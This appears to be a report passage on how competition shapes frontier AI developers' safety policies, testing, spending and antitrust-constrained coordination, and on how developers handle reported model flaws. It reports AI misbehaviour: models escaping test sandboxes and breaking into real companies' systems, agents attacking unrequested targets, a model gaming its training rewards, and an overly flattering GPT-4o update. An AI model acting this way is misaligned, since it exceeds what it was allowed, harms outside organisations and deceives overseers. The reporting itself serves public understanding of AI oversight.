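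Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not lower any existing protection, but they worried that dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They were fairly positive overall, partly because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive measures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more critical, arguing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises on which many people had based important decisions.

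Version 3.0 includes three new commitments that depend on competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Every rival with such a model, or close to having one, has strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall protection, delaying if necessary |
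| A rival has a better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these requires a delay when several developers are equally advanced and one is careless. The economic models predict the most pressure to cut corners in that situation. Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

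The first commitment matches the assumption in Armstrong and colleagues' model that a leader uses its lead to improve safety. It is only weak evidence for that assumption, because Anthropic would itself judge whether it had a significant lead, and a company that hopes to lead benefits if people believe its lead makes them safer. The commitment also sets a high threshold, since a "highly capable" model is roughly one that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

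In place of the old promise, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals. By April 2026 it reported meeting two of these goals, which were to launch research projects on unusually strong security and to finish an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still had the appendix on competitors.

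### Google DeepMind's changes in both directions

In February 2025 Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of its own safety protocols "may depend on" whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) drops that wording, but when Google decides whether a release's remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may now consider whether rivals' equally capable public models have few safeguards. In that case, its own release would probably add little risk. Unlike OpenAI's rule, Google's doesn't require the company to announce the adjustment or stay more protective than the rival.

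Google's stated reason resembles the other two companies'. Some precautions protect society much less if only one developer takes them.

Version 3.1 is stricter in other respects. It raises the security standard against insiders and well-resourced criminals, and adds earlier warning levels for some risks. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025, updated April 2026) say in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that these levels will help Google spot less extreme dangers sooner. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update a meaningful improvement, but criticises the limited role for outside experts and the lack of detail about who can block a release.

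Testing schedules have become looser. In 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning, the extra training that follows a model's main training. Version 3.1 of its safety framework requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first outside release, and again if a later version has improved enough to undermine the original judgment. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six in October 2024, saying that the shorter interval made its teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. That may well be true, but a company that wanted to move faster could also give that reason.

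The three frameworks are good evidence that developers consider their rivals when they make safety promises. They are weaker evidence about how much effort developers put into safety, because a company can increase its safety spending even as it scales back its promises.

### Money, staff and computing power

No leading AI developer is known to publish a regular, audited figure for its safety spending. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing in October 2026 shows revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and had committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. Anthropic can evidently afford a great deal of safety work, so time, computing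 power, skilled staff or willingness is more likely than money to limit that work.

Even if companies published safety budgets, the figures would be hard to compare. One company might count the cost of training a model to follow instructions, which makes it both safer and easier to sell, while another might count only work on catastrophic risks. A company's safety spending could also double from $200 million to $400 million yet fall from 10% to 5% of its budget, if total spending rose from $2 billion to $8 billion.

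The filing is more informative about incentives. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that risk warnings take up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages. Their length is weak evidence of Anthropic's incentives, since lawyers have their own reasons to be thorough. The State of AI, a news site, points out that a company is legally liable for what it tells investors, whereas Anthropic's earlier warnings about AI had done it little harm and helped it stand out from rivals.

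Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's central plan is to have AI build better AI, that Anthropic will lose to rivals if the plan fails, and that it won't slow down except as part of an industry-wide arrangement, which several proposals for a joint slowdown would provide. This is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic feels competitive pressure, though it doesn't show that the company has cut any particular test.

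Figures for safety staff and computing power are scattered and mostly old. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in 2024 that the number of people working on AGI safety there had fallen from about 30 to 16. His estimate covers only one company and leaves out other kinds of safety work.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that amount. The promised amount was fixed, so even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the share would have fallen to 2% once the company's total computing power had grown tenfold.

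Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy required it to use 1% of computing power to draw out a model's dangerous abilities in tests. The 2024 revision replaced that figure with a general requirement to match the effort a real attacker might make. Because the 1% was for testing a model, it can't be compared with the 20% that OpenAI pledged to long-term research.

Staff numbers will also become a less useful measure of safety work as AI takes over more of it. The filing says Anthropic's models increasingly do its research, including its safety research. It warns that misbehaving models could undermine that research, and that Anthropic may become less able to measure how well its models follow its intentions. A company could therefore do more safety research each year and have less reason to trust the results.

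### Testing time and published results

OpenAI's testing periods seem to have become much shorter. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023, while some testers of a newer model, o3, had less than a week.

Comparing the length of the tests exaggerates the change if the shorter tests involved more people or automation. Ten people working for 30 days and 60 people working for five days both provide 300 days of work. OpenAI said in its framework that it could now improve its models more often, so it needed automated tests that could keep up, as well as slower expert studies. But some problems take time to find however many people are looking, for instance when a tester has to learn how a model behaves before thinking of a way to misuse it.

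*The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a column about Chinese AI companies, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026. Developers published a safety report with only 3.6% of them, or about 31. Many of the other releases may have been small models that posed little danger, so the percentage doesn't show how often developers neglected a necessary test.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, has asked independent experts to grade companies on their safety practices. These are the overall grades in its first two reports.

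| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− |
| xAI | D− | D |
| Meta | F | D |
| Zhipu | D | F |

None of the six letter grades rose or fell by more than two steps, counting pluses and minuses, and the three leading developers all improved during a period of close competition. However, the institute changed its criteria between the reports, which may partly explain the improvement. The grades are more useful for comparing companies within one report than for tracking changes between reports. Even then, they depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a careful but secretive developer would score badly.

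### Precautions that cost something

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, gave up some of its model's ability for the sake of safety by removing material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

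Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, so it could not rely on monitoring users or blocking their requests later. Removing the material before release was one of the few precautions it could take. This also made the model less useful to legitimate customers, because security staff use many of the same skills to find and repair flaws.

The sacrifice was modest, though. Moonshot's previous model scored 33%, so the company gave up only about a sixth of the improvement, and the new model was still far better at hacking than the old one. Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on one independent index in December. The case shows that a developer under strong competition will accept some loss of capability for safety, but not that it would give up its lead.

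Thorbecke reports that other Chinese companies became more careful that autumn. Tencent published an 81-page account of its Hy4 model that included outside tests of extreme risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek paid a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing it in stages, and Alibaba kept its most powerful model closed. Alibaba's decision may have been partly commercial, since it is easier to charge for a model that nobody can download.

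Developers have copied their rivals' safety precautions as well as their excuses. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to its own, and that some companies built similar filters against requests for help with biological weapons. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, twelve developers had published safety policies by December 2025. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse, and it later described the cost as reasonable. That same month, though, it narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, arguing that they added little to the risk at that stage.

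Anthropic's dispute with the US military was much more expensive. The company refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August but that an appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

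This was a restriction on how a customer could use the models rather than an investment in reliability, but it shows how competition can weaken a precaution. A customer who dislikes one developer's limits can look for a developer with looser ones. The first developer then loses the sale, and the use it objected to may go ahead anyway. A sole supplier could have held out longer, though it could also have imposed much less defensible conditions.

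### Explanations other than competition

Government pressure on releases grew in 2026. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, although the order denies creating one.

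A rule like this could change the effect of competition. If every American developer waits 30 days, none of them loses customers to another by waiting, and only foreign developers gain. But if the government delays one company and not its rivals, only that company is put at a disadvantage. These effects would be easier to study if the administration published its decisions, but The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

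The order cannot explain the three framework revisions, which all came earlier, but it may help explain why companies accepted delays in the summer. Governments have also pushed companies to be less cautious, as in the dispute over military use. Chinese officials recently announced plans for AI legislation, and a September policy document added loss of human control to its list of risks. Both came before or around the time of the autumn precautions in China, so Chinese companies may have been preparing for regulation.

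Public incidents could have had a similar effect. Several developers admitted in 2026 that their models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. These disclosures may have influenced Moonshot, which cut its model's hacking ability shortly afterward, but they came too late to have affected the framework revisions.

Employees are another source of pressure. Thorbecke mentions reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic feared unreleased models were becoming too powerful to launch safely. The State of AI describes a man named Coxon, who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He told the Wall Street Journal that the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. His account supports the claim about competition, but it also suggests a limit, since a developer that neglects safety may lose the people it needs to build its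 next model, especially if they can find work at a more careful rival.

Investors may pressure a developer to hurry even if it has no close rivals. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares at valuations of several trillion dollars and needed steadily better models to justify them. A monopolist with the same valuation would also need growth. It might get some by raising prices but would still have a reason to release new products quickly.

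The effects of improving capability are probably the hardest to separate from those of competition. More capable models need stronger safeguards, so a company may increase its precautions even if it cares no more about safety than before. The next set of safeguards may also be much more expensive, which makes earlier promises harder to keep. Anthropic's history fits this well, since it met the requirements it could afford and dropped its promise before the more difficult ones applied. A sole developer might have done the same because of the expense.

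### Why so few developers cannot settle the question

Fewer than ten companies have developed leading models over the past three years, and they all face the same market. A researcher who recorded the safety effort of nine developers every quarter for three years would have 108 entries but at most 12 measurements of market concentration, because concentration has only one value per quarter. Jo's browser study had the same problem with 40 measurements.

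Those 12 measurements would also follow a trend. Between 2023 and 2026, rivals caught up with OpenAI, models became more capable, revenue rose sharply and governments changed their policies. Any change in safety effort would coincide with all of these changes. A researcher could remove a steady trend from the data, but that would also remove most of the change in concentration.

The companies' safety policies aren't independent of each other. OpenAI's 2025 framework cites Anthropic's policy as a parallel to its reports on capabilities and Meta's framework as an influence on its criteria for choosing risks. If one company changes its policy for its own reasons and two others copy it, the three similar revisions amount to one piece of evidence. Even three independent companies would prove little, because if each were equally likely to become stricter or looser, all three would move in the same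 direction a quarter of the time.

Safety practices could also affect market concentration. A developer with a good safety record may attract business customers and gain market share. A developer that tests for longer may fall behind, which could leave the market more concentrated among less careful companies. A researcher who saw concentration rise and testing time fall might then wrongly conclude that concentration had reduced testing.

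A better study would look for sudden events that affect some of a developer's products and not others. Suppose a developer sells a coding assistant and a medical assistant, and a strong new rival enters only the coding market. Before the rival arrives, the developer tests each new version of either product for 60 days. Afterwards it tests the coding assistant for 40 days and the medical one for 52. Testing has fallen by 20 days in coding and 8 in medicine. The 8-day drop probably has another cause, so the estimated effect of the rival is the 12-day difference. This assumes that testing would otherwise have changed equally in both markets. The method also works only for tests specific to each product, because both assistants may use the same underlying model.

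For the underlying models, researchers could compare the testing developers planned with the testing they did. If a rival unexpectedly launches a better model, some developers will be in the middle of testing and others will have nothing ready to release. Companies would have to record the planned length of each test, the hours and computing power they used, and any problems they had found but not fixed by release. They could give these records to a regulator in confidence.

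Such a study would need many launches. If testing periods typically differ by about 20 days for unrelated reasons, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 18 days between the average for ten launches under sudden pressure and the average for ten without. With 40 of each, that margin would fall to about nine days, but the industry would take years to produce that many launches.

Even a clear result would measure the effect of having a close rival, not the effect of market concentration, because a new model can close the technical gap without changing any company's market share. A merger between leading developers, or the failure of one, would test concentration more directly, but only if the companies had already started keeping comparable records.

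## The 2026 proposal to let AI rivals coordinate on safety

Rival developers could stop racing without merging if they agreed on how carefully to proceed and kept competing on price and quality. In the second half of 2026, the heads of the leading American AI companies asked for something like this, though part of what they wanted may well be illegal under current law.

### Who asked for what

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for the most advanced models. It would be modelled on FINRA, the private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first share new models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and Hassabis wanted it running by the end of the year.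 Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reported that the body could also coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks. A summary by Enterprise DNA adds that the reviews would cover both open and closed models and eventually become a condition of release in the United States. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note that Bloomberg reported on 17 July that the White House was reviewing a plan also modelled on FINRA.

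Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a government agency closer to the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

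Antitrust law became central in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned that AI was speeding up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
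3. Democratic governments seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, not to halt training. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. He wrote that some of the coordination in the second step was "legally challenging" and would need government support. Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that within a day, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with Amodei about slowing down.

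AI companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, Law360 reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A much narrower bill, which Senators Banks and Schiff backed in July, would exempt only the sharing of information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026).

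### Why an agreement to wait is a legal problem

Suppose three developers have new models ready in March and agree to hold them until June for more testing. Customers wait three months for better products, and no developer has to cut its prices in response to a rival's launch. A cartel that held back products to keep prices high would have the same effect on customers.

The US Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most of them by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements between rivals to limit output, without considering the justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a joint pause could fall into this category.

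Courts might not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI companies, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from them. But a company would still risk years of litigation and triple damages.

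European Union law bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. It exempts an agreement that brings technical or economic benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Companies can therefore argue for benefits such as safer products more directly in Europe, but they must prove that the agreement meets all four conditions.

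| What rivals agree on | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing test results and warnings | Rule of reason; low risk if they leave out prices and launch plans | Usually lawful with the same omissions |
| Common safety standards | Rule of reason; riskier if the standard excludes a competitor | Usually lawful if anyone can take part, the process is open and adoption is voluntary |
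| Release dates or limits on development | May be automatically illegal | Probably a restriction by object; the companies must prove the exception applies |

These categories overlap, because a promise not to release a model until it meets a standard also affects its release date. Felstead discusses a scheme by Alaga and Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it and notifies its rivals. The rivals then pause similar models until someone has investigated and reduced the danger. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, high if they sign a pact, and somewhere in between if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor. But the commitments, notices, checks and penalties that would make a pause work are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

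### Would each developer wait if the others did?

Martin compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither will slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. In the example from Choi and colleagues' model, that assurance may or may not be enough.

When the two developers' risks were perfectly correlated, each earned $50 million more if both waited than if both released early. But a developer that broke an agreement to wait would gain another $35 million, so the expected penalty for cheating would have to exceed that amount. If evaluators caught half of all violations, the fine would have to exceed $70 million. When the risks were independent, releasing alone paid less than waiting alongside the rival, so each developer would only need to be confident that the other was waiting.

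Embedded evaluators, which Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks, could provide that confidence, but they can't impose fines. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can punish the banks. Karpf's objection holds in the case with correlated risks, which may be the more realistic one because developers use similar methods.

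### The charge that safety rules protect incumbents

In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow (2026) argues that AI companies fear competition more than their own products. Customers can switch chatbots so easily, he argues, that each developer has to keep paying for better models just to keep them. The developers could escape this by promising not to compete, but that would be illegal and would leave the market open to Chinese open-weight models, which he says are only four months behind. Alarm about superintelligence could win them both permission for the pact and protection from Chinese competition.

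Others share the suspicion. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an exemption at the same time. He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to letting makers of branded drugs design the approval process for cheap generics. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow.

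This kind of abuse has happened before. In 1980 American makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a fire-safety association's meeting with their own recruits to keep cheaper plastic pipes out of its model code. The meeting rejected the plastic pipes by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers said plastic was dangerous in a fire, but in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that they were not immune from antitrust liability.

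Supporters can reply that the companies have made some sacrifices. Anthropic opened itself to evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety concerns would delay his company's stock market listing. Axios also reported that the leaders wanted rules only for the few models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, not a broad crackdown. Karpf argues that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's own listing.

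Arguments about motive can't settle much, because an agreement that ended a race to the bottom would make its members richer, and both sides should expect the companies to want one. The terms of the agreement are more informative. A rule that every model above a certain capability must pass the same test is easier to defend than a rule that developers must be able to withdraw a model after release, which would exclude every open-weight model, however safe. Doctorow's own argument suggests that a pact among American companies would have little commercial value to them if customers could switch to Chinese models. An exemption that came with new barriers to those models would therefore deserve more suspicion than an exemption alone.

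### Alternatives to an exemption

In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company), alleging an illegal agreement to slow down. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need a waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Public agreement about a goal doesn't prove a pact, but the case gives companies another reason to avoid even lawful cooperation.

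On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord. It sets out four layers of checks on each company, with roles for outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as self-regulation. A moral obligation would do little to deter a developer that could gain $35 million by cheating.

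Critics of the exemption have suggested other ways to cooperate. Hanley and Rao propose a structure for safety talks to use until Washington has what they consider real leadership. Government officials could supervise such talks and keep prices and launch plans off the agenda. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, an analysis by the lawyer Miller, finds that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

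Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. Companies can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. One expert thought a standard-setting organisation could work within current law, and another preferred direct regulation. A third warned that if agencies could excuse harm to competition for the sake of safety, they might later do so for many other goals. The Justice Department and the FTC have opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors.

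Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution, because companies that stop work when the law requires it are not conspiring. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such a law would largely solve the antitrust problem, but it could still favor incumbents, because a badly designed law can exclude rivals as effectively as a cartel.

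As of early December, neither Congress nor the agencies appear to have granted an exemption, and Hassabis's standards body does not appear to be operating. The administration has called the companies' request "moat-digging", so a broad exemption seems unlikely soon.

### Can coordination replace a merger?

The invented safety test from the start of this report gives a rough answer. The test costs $10 million, and delay costs a developer $8 million if its rival releases first but only $1 million if both wait. If buyers can judge safety, skipping the test costs a developer $15 million in lost customers. Most of those customers go to the rival, so the two firms together lose much less than $15 million.

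| Arrangement | Buyers cannot judge, damages $12m | Buyers cannot judge, damages $4m | Buyers can judge, damages $4m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals compete | Skip | Skip | Test |
| Rivals merge, or agree on whatever earns them most together | Test | Skip | Skip |
| Rivals may agree only on a minimum | Test | Skip | Test |
| Government requires the test | Test | Test | Test |

Rivals that were completely free to coordinate would make the same choices as a merged company, which is the joint-profit benchmark that economists use. They would test in the first case, where delay had been the obstacle, but would stop testing in the third, where only the fear of losing customers had made them test. An agreement that sets a minimum but lets each company do more would lead to testing in both cases.

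In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a combined €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. An antitrust exemption for AI companies would therefore need to forbid any agreement that limits how much safety work a company does.

The middle column best describes large-scale harm, since buyers can't judge the risk and developers would pay for little of the damage. Coordination doesn't help in this case because a developer has too little to gain from the test, even if it loses nothing by waiting. Executives may care about preventing a catastrophe for reasons other than having to pay damages, as Amodei says he does. Otherwise, someone has to require the test for it to happen.

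Sharing tests can bring some of the same benefit with much less legal risk. If three developers split the $10 million cost, each would spend $3.3 million on testing and lose $8 million from delay, for a total of $11.3 million. That is less than the $12 million in damages each would avoid in the first case, so all three would run the test without agreeing on release dates. This works only if most of the cost comes from developing a method that all three can use.

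### Developers outside the agreement

Suppose American companies are four months ahead and halve their pace, while Chinese developers keep going at full speed. The Chinese developers gain half a month every month and catch up after eight months. In that time, the American companies make four months' worth of progress, which gives them four extra months for safety work. A gentler slowdown would last longer but gain the same four months before the lead was gone, less than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

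He therefore wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China while seeking an agreement with its government. If a shortage of chips held Chinese developers to 80% of the American companies' former pace, the Americans could also slow to 80% without losing their lead, gaining about 2.4 months a year. The outsiders might also slow down on their own if part of their progress had come from training their models on American models' answers.

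Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, argues that China won't adopt the same constraints and that a regulator would hold back American companies. The US and Chinese governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but it falls far short of an agreement to limit the pace of AI development.

Hassabis's plan to make review a condition of release in the United States could cover foreign companies that sell there. It would work less well for open-weight models, because anyone can copy one once a developer abroad has published it. American businesses would probably obey a ban and lose a cheaper supplier, but someone planning an attack could still download the model.

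## Fixing reported flaws in AI models, compared with patching software

Even if the law required every developer to test its models before release, some flaws would get through, and outsiders would find them. The software studies judged vendors' responses by how long they took to release a patch, but for AI models it is hard to establish when that period starts and when it ends.

### Who receives a report

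Someone who finds a flaw in an AI model can report it to the developer, a cybersecurity body such as CERT, or one of several public databases of AI incidents. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 of these reporting schemes. The developers' forms cover only their own products, and the forms range from 7 to 53 fields. Many AI researchers didn't know which form applied to the flaw they had found, or that the forms existed.

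Reports also tend to stay with the developer that receives them. Eight of the 12 schemes involve some coordination between organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. They think competition is part of the reason. In the shared-flaw study, competition seemed to speed up repairs, but it can only do so if each vendor knows it has the flaw.

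Longpre, Klyman and colleagues called for standard report forms, legal protection for well-meaning researchers and a way to alert every affected developer in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). FLARE-AI, an attempt to build part of this, lets a person send one report to several developers and coordinating bodies. Its designers have tested the form with security researchers but have not yet measured whether it speeds up repairs.

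### Deadlines and response times

Software researchers usually give a vendor 90 days before publishing a flaw. AI developers appear to have no agreed equivalent. Some laws now require developers to report harm, which is different from requiring repairs by a deadline. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to tell the state about certain critical safety incidents within 15 days. In August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) released a letter to Meta calling for federal disclosure requirements covering tests of such models.

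Nobody appears to have published a set of repair times for AI models comparable to the CERT records, so the evidence consists of individual cases. SecurityWeek reported that Google eventually mitigated a flaw in Gemini that the security firm Noma had reported in May. It also said that findings another firm, Zenity, reported to Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2025 and early 2026 remained unpatched at the time of writing. These cases can't show how quickly any developer usually fixes flaws, especially as journalists may be more interested in slow repairs.

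### What a fix consists of

A developer has roughly four ways to respond to a flaw.

| Fix | What the developer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Adds a separate program that blocks certain requests, answers or actions | The model itself keeps the fault |
| Changed instruction | Rewrites the text that the model receives before each task | The model may not follow it |
| Retraining | Changes the model's parameters | It takes longer, may work only partly and can alter other behaviour |
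| Withdrawal | Stops offering the model or returns to an earlier version | Users also lose what was good about it |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes both safeguards outside the model and changes to training, mostly for models the company was still training or testing. A new filter checks for attempts by a model to leave a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also advised outside testers to phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts about the test. In February, it discarded three days of training on one model, which had begun to game its rewards, and resumed from an earlier copy. In April, it stopped changing its training tasks for about a month while staff checked them and flagged more than 10% for problems.

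Starting in April, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that a developer with close rivals will sometimes accept delays to its products.

A developer can withdraw a flawed update quickly when it still has a good earlier version. In April 2025, OpenAI began removing an update to its GPT-4o model three days after releasing it, because the update had made the model excessively flattering.

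### The intrusions of 2026

The closest AI has come to a flaw shared by several vendors is a set of break-ins by AI models during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had all hired the same testing firm, Irregular. In a typical test, the model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular was supposed to keep the test machines off the internet but failed to, so some models searched for their target online and broke into real organisations' systems. In several cases, the fictional company had the same name as a real one.

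The public learned of this in stages, starting with a separate incident at OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | What the company disclosed | Its response |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI: models escaped an isolated test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models | Brought in outside advisers and promised a technical report |
| 30 July | Anthropic: three incidents in Irregular's tests | Stopped its cybersecurity tests and alerted the organisations it could reach |
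| 4 August | OpenAI: incidents at two outside testers, one of them Irregular | Blamed the setup of the tests, along with its models' growing abilities |
| 5 August | Meta: one incident | Blamed an error by Irregular and promised a full account |
| 9 September | Anthropic: a fourth incident, from January | Agreed to an independent investigation by METR |
| 18 September | Google: three incidents, from May | Contacted the affected organisations; Irregular changed its procedures |

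OpenAI's Hugging Face incident differed from those in Irregular's tests because the models got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) quotes Irregular describing the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Irregular later said that Google's case had the same cause and that it had notified the relevant developers in late July, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports. Google confirmed its incidents about seven weeks after that notification, once the Wall Street Journal had reported them. It said it had not spoken earlier because "the model acted appropriately", according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026). Gemini had stopped after getting in and had reportedly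 taken no data.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that this was mainly one supplier's failure rather than four developers separately losing control of their models. That makes it resemble a flaw in a shared software component. Irregular's chief executive said the firm corrected the setup the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. The developers therefore had no patch to race to release. They differed in how soon they told the public, which the software studies didn't measure.

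One developer's disclosure can lead another to find flaws of its own, even when the two incidents have different causes. Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that OpenAI's report of 21 July prompted it to search its own records. Two days later it began the search and stopped its tests, and by the next day it had found all three incidents. The first two affected organisations it reached hadn't noticed anything. The order of the companies' disclosures doesn't show that they were reacting to each other, and the link is known in this case only because Anthropic gave its reason.

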